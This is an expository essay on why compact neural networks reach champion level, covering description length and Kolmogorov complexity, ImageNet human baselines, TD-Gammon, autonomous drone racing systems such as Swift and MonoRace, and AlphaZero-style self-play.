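# Why neural networks with short descriptions can outperform people at specific tasks

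## What counts as a simple network and as beating people

Neural networks play chess, Go and several other games better than any human player, and they match or beat people at some recognition and control tasks. People need years of practice to reach the top in these fields, but the code that trains a network may fill only a few pages, and in some cases the finished network fits in a file of a few kilobytes. To explain how such a short description can produce so much skill, we first need to define "simple network" and "better than people", since each can mean several things.

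A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units of the same kind, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. It then passes the result to the units in the next layer. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. A layer of 50 units with 100 inputs each has 5,000 weights and 50 constants, which take up about 20 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits per number.

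In a game, the network's input encodes the position, and its output is a policy, a value, or both. A policy maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, such as 60% for one chess move and 25% for another. A value estimates how the situation will turn out, such as an expected score of 0.7 for the side to move.

### Four things that may be short or long

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. For a neural network, this could be the length of the training program plus the rules of the task, the trained weights, the compressed weights, or an explanation a person could follow of how the network makes decisions. These four lengths can differ enormously for the same network.

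Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, estimate that a network that recognises objects in photographs can be trained with less than 100 lines of code, perhaps five kilobytes of text. The trained network has millions of weights, and a million weights at 32 bits each take up four megabytes. Engineers can shrink the network by deleting weights that contribute little, storing the rest at lower precision, or training a smaller network to copy its outputs (distillation). But according to Lillicrap and Kording, by 2019 such methods could not readily bring networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, or some 400 kilobytes at full precision. Nobody had a readable account of how these networks work, either. A researcher can inspect every weight and every intermediate result and still be unable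 to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

The 100 lines also leave out the training data, about 1.2 million labelled images, which supplies most of what ends up in the weights. A training program for a board game can contain the complete rules and use them to generate every position the network trains on, but no such rules exist for photographs.

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to contrast a short account with a long one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a policy of three rules never loses. No one knows a comparably short way to evaluate a position in Go. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of instructional books have long tried to distil the game and have largely failed.

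These failed attempts are evidence that no short account exists, but they don't prove it. Lillicrap and Kording also appeal to the size of the game, which has roughly 10^1600 reasonably probable games (800 moves with 100 options each), but a large number of possible games doesn't rule out a short account. Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, can have arbitrarily many possible games, and its winning rule fits on one line.

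Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a system that handles many tasks at a human level should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only labels pictures, because people can do both. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and appear to hold more than a megabyte of information about their own language. The argument applies to the weights and any readable account of them, but not to the training program, which Lillicrap and Kording take to be compact. They conjecture that the brain's rules for learning and development may likewise be far easier to understand than what those rules produce.

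### Kolmogorov complexity

Computer scientists have an idealised measure of how short a description can get. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is also random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed by a little over a quarter.

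Strings with short descriptions are rare because there are few short programs, and each prints at most one string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses this to show that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length cannot be compressed by more than two bits.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any Python program becomes a LISP program if you put a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of it. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of that interpreter, whatever x is, and the same argument works in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but Grünwald warns that the theorem is little help for short ones. A network of a few kilobytes is short, and an interpreter can easily be larger. The same problem arises with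 "a few pages of code", which call software libraries many times their size. It is fair to count the library as part of the language, since it contains nothing about Go, but that choice changes the measured length.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some bound B. The second program needs a fixed amount of code plus about 2 log B bits to state B, and for large B that total is less than B. So a program shorter than B bits would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. In practice, the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on the complexity of a network's weights, but there may always be a shorter description that no one has found.

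K does not count running time, and this is its most important feature for the present puzzle. A program that plays out every continuation of a Go game to the end, and then works backwards, would find a perfect move in any position. The program would fit on a page or two, but no computer could ever finish running it. Perfect Go therefore has a very short description in Kolmogorov's sense. Lillicrap and Kording find that Go lacks a short account that gives the value of a position immediately.

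The weights of a network raise the same difficulty. If the training program fixes its random choices in advance, running it again reproduces the weights exactly, so their complexity cannot be much greater than the length of the program plus any data it reads. AlphaZero learned board games from the rules alone, so it has no outside data to add. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that, under classical theory, such a system has then learned almost nothing, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper's alternative, epiplexity, is the length of the model that best compresses the data within a fixed limit on computation.

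### Two-part description length

A trained network usually gets most of its data right and some wrong, so a measure of its simplicity should account for its mistakes as well as its weights. Two-part description length does this with the sum L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D once the model is known. If the model assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so the data take fewer bits when the model gives them a higher probability.

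For an example, take Grünwald's repeating sequence of 10,000 bits and flip 100 of them at random places. Here are four ways to describe the result, leaving out small fixed overheads:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A biased coin, about 25.5% ones | 14 | about 8,190 | about 8,200 |
| "Repeat 0001", with a list of exceptions | 344 | 1,400 | 1,744 |
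| A full copy of the sequence | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The repeating rule is a program of 43 characters at 8 bits each, or 344 bits. Each exception takes another 14 bits, enough to identify any of 10,000 positions. With its 100 exceptions, the rule takes 1,744 bits, far fewer than the 10,000 in a full copy. The full copy has no errors, but it doesn't help predict the next thousand bits because it captures no pattern.

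For a neural network, H is the set of weights, and D might be a collection of labelled photographs or of positions with the best move marked. If describing the weights takes far fewer bits than they save in describing the data, the weights must capture some regularity in it. The weakness is in L(H) because, as Grünwald points out, the same model can be very long under one code and quite short under another. A network's weights can be encoded in many ways, such as with 32 bits each, with 8 bits each, or as the training program that regenerates them.

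### What "better than people" can mean

The most direct test is a match against a person. The rules decide who won, so nobody needs to agree on what good play is. The weakness is usually that there are too few games to rule out luck. If two players are equally strong and the game has no draws, a given player wins all five games of a five-game match about 3% of the time. The result also holds only for the conditions of the match, such as the thinking time, the hardware and the particular human opponent.

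Ratings pool the results of many games. On the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players. If one player stands D points above the other, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual score minus the expected score. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning within the group of players who produced it, and the same chess network can have a rating against people that is hundreds of points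 away from its rating against other programs.

For tasks without an opponent, researchers compare how many errors the network and people make on a test set, a collection of examples that the network did not see in training. This is probably the easiest of the three methods to get wrong, even though it looks the most straightforward, because someone has to choose the people, train them, and decide which answers are correct.

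### The ImageNet claim of 2015

The best-known case is a claim about ImageNet. In the contest version, a system names five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and the answer counts as right if the official label is among the five. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. The human figure was 5.1%, and they described their result as the first to surpass human-level performance on this task.

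The 5.1% error rate is one person's score, reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, averaging about one a minute. A second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. On the 204 images that both labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, was wrong on 4.9%. Testing a different person, or counting an image as correct if either of two people got it right, would have moved the human error rate by several points in either direction.

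The machine's lead of 0.16 percentage points was too small to show that it was more accurate than the annotator. With 1,500 images, sampling error puts the annotator's true error rate anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. He and colleagues also got the 4.94% by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the separate validation images.

Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, mostly between breeds and species (the collection has more than 100 kinds of dog), and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. The annotator's 5.1% error rate therefore depended in large part on how well one person had memorised the categories. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that were very small or thin in the picture, while the annotator made no errors of that sort. Kaiming He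 and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with five trained people over a year, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They first reviewed 40,000 images and recorded every correct label for each, so that a person or network needed only one guess and would not be marked wrong for naming a different object in the picture. On this measure, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best network of 2020, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%. The networks of early 2015, when the original claim was made, scored 3 to 9 percentage points below the people.

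The five labelers had all co-written the study, and three of them had seen the test images during the earlier review, which could have raised their scores. But one of the two who hadn't seen the images scored highest of the five. Shankar and colleagues also tested the people and the networks on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had gathered for a 2019 study by following ImageNet's original procedure. The best network's score dropped from 95.5% to 89.6%, while none of the five people's scores changed by more than a percentage point.

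Part of the problem was the labels used for scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* had estimated that only about 0.3% of the labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one valid label. These figures are for the validation set rather than the 2015 test set, and allowing five guesses hides many of the faults, but labels this unreliable can't settle a difference of a sixth of a percentage point. Correcting the labels raised the scores of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 points, and those of general models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points. The most likely reason is that networks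 trained on ImageNet's labels had learned patterns in how the images were labelled as well as what the objects looked like, an advantage that no human annotator had.

Even so, people may no longer be ahead. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the errors of models that scored above 97% on a corrected subset, and found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, although 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Volkov and colleagues found that by 2026 a language model working alone labelled these images better than crowd workers without special training, and that trained people working with a model did better than either.

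ImageNet is unusual mainly because people have checked it so thoroughly. *HumanVQA* (2026) surveyed 101 reports of benchmarks that test models on images and text together, and 52 of them give no human score. Of the other 49, one states how much time the people had, and one states the resolution of their screen.

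## Small networks that beat human champions

The best examples of small networks with champion-level skill come from backgammon and drone racing, which, unlike ImageNet, have clear winners. The control networks of two drones that beat world champions have about 10,000 and 21,000 weights. These take up 41 and 84 kilobytes, less than most photos on a phone. The oldest example, a backgammon network, is similar in size.

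### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program that looks several turns ahead soon has too many positions to examine. It needs to be good at judging positions instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to do this by playing against itself.

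The network's inputs encode how many checkers each side has at each location. They feed 40 hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. Four outputs estimate how likely each player is to win normally or to win a gammon, which counts double. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could reach and picks the best one. In 1998, Pollack and Blair encoded the board as Tesauro had, using 197 inputs. With that many inputs, 40 hidden units and four outputs, a network has 197 × 40 weights into the hidden layer, 40 × 4 weights out of it, and 44 constants that training also adjusts. That makes 8,084 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes.

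After each move, the training program changes the weights by this rule:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with k running from 1 to t

Here w(t) is the set of weights at step t, Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at that step, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that raises the estimate for position k fastest. If the estimate goes up from one position to the next, the rule raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The number α sets the size of the change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

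After 200,000 games, the network played at a strong intermediate level. It matched Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. To get closer to the champions, Tesauro added inputs he had designed by hand to express expert concepts. He later added a search of the opponent's replies, much shallower than the searches even small chess programs use.

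These stronger versions still lost all three series against top players, though by a smaller margin each time. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in 1991, and version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who trailed until the final game. A single game can be worth several points, so a one-point margin can't show which player was better.

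The program's choice of moves is stronger evidence. For about 30 years, experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by slotting, which leaves a checker exposed. TD-Gammon played out the positions after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, and splitting the two rearmost checkers gave better results. Because it played both sides, its own errors could have skewed these results, but top players who tried the split did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, considered the program's positional judgement far better than his own, although he said he was still better in some technical positions. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the network's judgement rivals that of human experts even without search.

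A network this small can play this well partly because it doesn't need accurate estimates. TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level choices often depend on smaller differences. But the candidate positions on any turn are similar, since each is one move away from the same position. The network's estimates for them are all wrong by about the same amount, so the errors cancel when the program compares them. Tesauro also found that the network first learned a weighted sum of the inputs, in which an exposed checker is always bad and a blocked point is always good. This weighted sum alone played better than a typical human beginner.

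Pollack and Blair showed that the learning rule could be simpler too. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all initially zero. Their program made small random changes to the current champion's weights, played the altered network against the champion, and moved the champion's weights toward the challenger's if the challenger won. This was enough to produce a competitive player, and Pollack and Blair suggested that the peculiar dynamics of backgammon might explain why.

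### Swift

A backgammon program contains the exact rules of the game, but a simulator can only approximate how a real drone flies. Drone racing pilots steer a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four propellers, through a series of gates while watching video from its camera on a headset. Speeds can exceed 100 km/h. In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in head-to-head races.

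In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three pilots, two of whom had been world champions in international leagues. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the race count alone is weak evidence that it is better. The times are more convincing, since Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's. Swift lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower.

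Swift's policy takes in 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and four for the previous command. It has two layers of 128 units and four outputs, with 21,124 weights in total. The outputs set the total thrust and three rates of rotation, which a conventional controller turns into motor commands. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy in simulation for 50 minutes on a workstation, then refined it with about 50 seconds of real flight data.

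Some of Swift's advantage came from hardware. It responded to sensor readings within 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots took 220 on average, and it left the starting podium an average of 120 milliseconds earlier. It also had motion sensors on board, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones accelerate. However, the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

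Swift's developers refined its policy with data from a motion-capture system, which used cameras around the track to measure the drone's exact position. A competition in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025 banned such systems and all other external aids. The organisers, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League, supplied the drones and allowed the autonomous teams one forward-facing camera and the onboard motion sensors. They did not let the teams measure the track precisely. The course had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and a race lasted two laps.

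A team from Delft University of Technology won with a system called MonoRace. As Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe, it first won the time trial between autonomous drones and then met three human world champions in a knockout tournament:

| Round | MonoRace | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent: no finishing time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau: no finishing time |
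| Final | no finishing time | Yuki: no finishing time |

The times in the table come from the organisers' radio timing. The drone's fastest flight, in the semi-final, took 16.56 seconds according to its own position estimates. The drone's top speed during the competition was 28.23 metres per second, or just over 100 km/h.

MonoRace won the title, but the results don't show by how much it beat its human opponents because none of them has a recorded time. The fastest recorded human time in the remaining heats was 19.14 seconds, set in a close race between two pilots for third place, and was about two and a half seconds slower than MonoRace's semi-final time. Autonomy was not an advantage in itself, as two other teams' autonomous drones failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots.

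The control network has three layers of 64 units. It runs on the drone's flight controller, a small 480-megahertz processor, and sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. Swift's network instead sent its commands through a conventional controller.

Its size follows from the layers. With d inputs, the first layer has 64d weights and 64 constants. The second and third layers each have 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers, and the output layer has 64 × 4 + 4 = 260. The total is

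64d + 64 + 4,160 + 4,160 + 260 = 64d + 8,644

Bahnam and colleagues give the number of inputs, d, as 24, so the network has 10,180 weights, which take up about 41 kilobytes at 32 bits each. But the inputs they list seem to add up to only 20: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, four for the motor speeds, and four for the position and heading of the next gate. With 20 inputs, the network would have 9,924 weights. In either case, the network is less than half the size of Swift's policy.

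### What the ten thousand weights leave out

The camera takes 90 pictures a second, and a program cuts each one down to the 147,456 pixels most likely to show the next gates. A second neural network, GateNet, marks which of these pixels belong to a gate, and the control network never receives an image. GateNet runs on a separate graphics processor and learned from seven computer-generated images for every real, hand-labelled one.

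Ordinary code then fits straight lines to the edges of the marked areas and takes their intersections as the gate's corners, which keeps the corners accurate even if GateNet has rounded them off. It calculates the drone's position from the corners and a map of the track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges this position with motion sensor readings. The control network gets its 24 numbers only after these steps. A human pilot has to do all of this by eye, so the 10,180 weights cover only part of the skill the pilots used in the race.

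The training program contained more knowledge than the rules of racing. Its simulator modeled the drone's thrust, drag, rotation and motor response using equations with 30 adjustable parameters, which the team estimated from high-speed flights. At the start of each simulated flight, the program randomly changed the parameters, most of them by up to 40% or 50%, so that the policy would still work if the real drone differed from the model. Training also used a value network, which the drone did not need in flight. For the two fastest policies, this network had three layers of 256 units, or about 138,000 weights if it took the same inputs as the policy.

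The engineers also had to define good flying. Their reward formula has eight terms, including rewards for approaching and passing a gate and penalties for crashing, spinning fast, crossing a gate off-centre and pointing the camera away from the next gate. One early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

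The team made more decisions at the event, where it trained several policies. The six it describes completed the course in about 16 to 23 seconds. They differed in their reward settings, the amount of random variation during training and the width of the simulated gates. That width was at most 0.55 metres so that the policy would keep well clear of the real frames. The engineers trained the fastest policy, M16, starting from the second fastest, M17. Crashes and repairs tended to shift the camera on its flexible mount, so after each one the team flew a lap with a slower, safer policy and used the recorded images to work out the new camera angle.

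M17 won the time trial but crashed in two of its seven flights. In both crashes, the acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 g, and the false readings made the drone's position estimate wrong. The team then changed the software to use the accelerations predicted by the simulator's equations whenever the measured values differed greatly from them. M17 completed all three of its remaining flights, which is encouraging, but three flights are too few to show that the problem was fixed. The slowest policy, M23, succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. In ten other flights, electrical interference spoiled between 8% and 75% of the camera images, and two of those flights ended in crashes. In the worst one, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

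Some of the hand-built steps may be unnecessary. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a system that turns GateNet's marked pixels into motor commands without separate corner detection or a Kalman filter. The system reached 21 metres per second on a real drone, but it has not raced against people. Its learned model also estimates the drone's position, so it does more than MonoRace's control network.

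### Racing against several opponents

MonoRace could not detect other drones. This didn't matter in the knockout, but in a separate race between four autonomous drones it flew into another team's aircraft and came third. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for this kind of race.

The policy receives the relative position and velocity of every other drone. During training, three quarters of its opponents were earlier versions of itself, with recent versions more likely to appear. The rest came from a fixed group of 20 policies with other styles, including some that flew as fast as possible and ignored the other drones. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone pushes down onto those below. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card, not counting the time needed to create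 the 20 fixed policies.

The resulting network is much larger than MonoRace's. It has a layer of 256 units with memory, which lets it use what happened earlier in the race, followed by two layers of 512 units. These layers have about 700,000 weights, not counting the part that processes the opponents' positions. Geles and colleagues compared training methods rather than network sizes, so a much smaller network might be able to do the same.

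They raced the policy against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also flown against Swift, over three laps of a 75-metre course:

| Best time | Policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| First lap from the start, flying alone | 5.540 s | 6.627 s |
| Three laps from the start, flying alone | 16.065 s | 17.109 s |
| One lap with a flying start | 5.10 s | 5.19 s |

Most of the policy's advantage over Schaepper seems to come from the start. Its lead over three laps is about as large as its lead over the first lap, and with a flying start the two are almost equally fast. The autonomous drones began in the air, while Schaepper chose to take off from a podium. However, the researchers delayed the drones by 50 to 250 milliseconds to imitate human reactions.

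The difference was bigger when they raced each other. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. In four races against three autonomous drones, he averaged 58% and they averaged 92%. He finished ahead of an autonomous drone only once, when two of them collided and he came second. He said falling behind early pushes a pilot into riskier flying, so the start may have decided many of these races.

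The conditions also favoured the policy. It received the positions of all the drones from 42 motion-capture cameras and ran on a desktop computer beside the track, while Schaepper had only the video from his drone. The races therefore compare control and tactics but not visual perception, which most of the MonoRace system was devoted to.

In simulation, four copies of a policy trained to fly alone all chose the same line when they raced each other, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. Training against varied opponents cut the crash rate from 78% to 23%, averaged over simulated races of different sizes. It added only 0.03 seconds to the average lap in a large set of four-drone races.

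### How small a flight controller can get

Networks can be much smaller than MonoRace's if the drone only has to fly steadily from place to place. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest networks that could bring a quadcopter to a given point and hold it there. They did not test racing or compare the results with human pilots.

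Their networks take 12 numbers for the drone's state and set the thrust of the four rotors. With two hidden layers of N units, they have N² + 18N + 4 weights. A policy passed if simulated flights showed, with 99% confidence, that it would break a safety limit or miss its guaranteed score in no more than 1% of situations. The results depended on how often the network could issue commands:

| Units per hidden layer | Weights | Program memory | Passed at 50 commands a second | Passed at 100 commands a second |
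|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 824 bytes | no | no |
| 4 | 92 | 1,028 bytes | no | yes |
| 8 | 212 | 1,524 bytes | yes | yes |
| 16 | 548 | 2,868 bytes | yes | yes |
| 32 | 1,604 | 7,096 bytes | yes | yes |

Even the largest of these networks took about a quarter of a millisecond per decision on a microcontroller, the kind of cheap chip that runs household appliances, so the chip was idle more than 97% of the time.

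Finding the small networks took far more computation than running them. Cao and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which makes many random changes to the weights, tries each version in simulation, and shifts the weights towards the versions that did better. For the quadcopter, this search could take more than ten hours on a cluster with up to 1,000 processor cores. A standard reinforcement learning method, which also learns from rewards, took about three hours on a single core, but none of its quadcopter policies passed the test at any of these sizes.

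Cao and colleagues also tried adding the network's output to that of a simple controller based on an approximate model of the drone. With this controller added, all five network sizes passed in simulation, even the one with 44 weights. They then flew the best policy of each type on a real quadcopter in a small indoor cage. The network alone reached all its targets, but the combined version crashed at both command rates. They blamed the crashes on differences between the approximate model and the real drone. In a more detailed simulation where these differences were small, the combined version had flown better than the network alone.

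## How self-play turns short rules into skill

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from the AI company DeepMind, play board games far better than any person. AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, while AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their networks are large. The one that AlphaGo Zero trained in three days has about 22.8 million weights, which take up 91 megabytes, more than 2,000 times as much as MonoRace's control network. The training program, however, is short. It contains the rules of the game but no human games, and it produces all its training data through self-play.

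TD-Gammon also learned from self-play, but during training it scored only the positions it could reach on the current turn. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues added a much deeper search to the training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The network learns to predict what the search will find, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

### From a position to a training example

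For each position, the network outputs a policy p over the legal moves and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't contain. The program adds this position to the tree and runs the network on it once to estimate its value. If the game is over, it uses the actual result instead. It then goes back along the path and updates the average value of every move, flipping the sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800.

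The program then counts how many simulations tried each move from the current position. AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, in proportion to these counts, and after that always played the move with the highest count. The program also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search, so that the search may try even moves the network rates very low.

When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the share of visits each move received, and the other is z from the point of view of the player to move. Training shifts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The updated network then guides the search in new games.

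### The selection rule

At each position s on the way down the tree, the program picks the move a with the highest sum of value and exploration bonus:

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through move a, and P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives this move. N(s,a) counts visits to the move, and N(s) counts visits to all moves from the position. The bonus is large for moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as the visits increase. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses 1.5.

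Suppose that c is 1.5 and the search has made 12 visits so far. Move A has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.1 and 10 visits. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, but its average value is 0.3 after 2 visits. The square root of 12 is about 3.46, so the scores are:

A: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.46 / 11 ≈ 0.38

B: 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.46 / 3 ≈ 0.47

The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A six times B's probability. If that simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns a value of −0.6, B's average falls to 0 and its score to about 0.14, so the search goes back to A. If B's average stays at 0.3, the search visits B two more times before returning to A.

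If both averages stayed the same and only A and B received visits, B would have about 678 visits and A about 122 after 800 visits in total. The search would then favour B by more than five to one, although the network initially favoured A by six to one. The next version of the network trains on the search's visit counts.

The search can improve on the network even though all its estimates come from that network. It looks at positions further along in the game, where the consequences of a move are easier to see, and averages the estimates for many of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that the errors in these estimates tend to cancel out in a large average.

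### The loss

The training program measures the network's error on each example with a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖w‖²

The first term compares the predicted value with the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the policy with the visit shares. If A and B are the only moves and their visit shares are 0.15 and 0.85, this term is about 1.68 when the policy still favours A by six to one, and falls to its minimum of 0.42 when the policy matches the shares. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant k, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It keeps the weights small so that the network is less likely to memorise individual games.

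### How the rules reach the opening

At the start of training, the weights are random, so the policy and the values are meaningless. The only real information comes from finished games, which the rules can score. In a small enough game, this would be all a program needs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, by Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), gives the exact method, value iteration, which updates the value of every position from the values of the positions one move later:

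V_new(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) − V_old(s′)]

Here s′ is the position after move a, and R(s,a) is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. The minus sign is there because V_old(s′) is the value for the opponent. The first pass gives the correct value for every position one move from the end, the second pass for those two moves from the end, and so on. AlphaGo Zero's games could last at most 722 moves, so 722 passes would solve Go under that limit. But each pass would have to cover all of Go's roughly 10^170 positions (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*).

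Self-play approximates this method by updating only the positions that come up in games between reasonable players, and the network applies what it learns to similar positions. The knowledge probably still spreads backwards from the end of the game. Once the network can evaluate positions that are nearly decided, a search that reaches those positions can use their values to evaluate slightly earlier ones.

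Boige and colleagues tested how much of the learning depends on tree search. They trained a network using the one-step rule above instead of tree search, and compared it with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure the errors exactly. The simpler method learned more accurate values, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. When it played against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, looking only one move ahead itself, it won clearly at Hex and lost narrowly at Connect Four.

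This suggests that, at least in small games, the essential step is to train each estimate on information from later in the game, and that tree search is only one way to get that information. But in Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-step player was weaker than a search-based program, and Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-size Go.

### Why the loop climbs past human play

A network trained to copy people is unlikely to become better than they are. The computer scientist Satinder Singh made this point about AlphaGo Zero in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*. DeepMind tested it by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, while the self-taught AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained network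 within 24 hours of training, and it was worse at predicting human moves partly because it had found better ones.

A program that starts by learning from human games can still surpass people if it then trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master, which had the same design as AlphaGo Zero, started from human games and then won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, later beat it by 89 games to 11, so human examples were unnecessary, but this doesn't show that they did any harm.

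Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. If one player wins 99% of the games, the result of each game carries only about 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when each player wins half. A beginner who always loses to a champion therefore learns very little from the results. In self-play, both sides improve together, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones.

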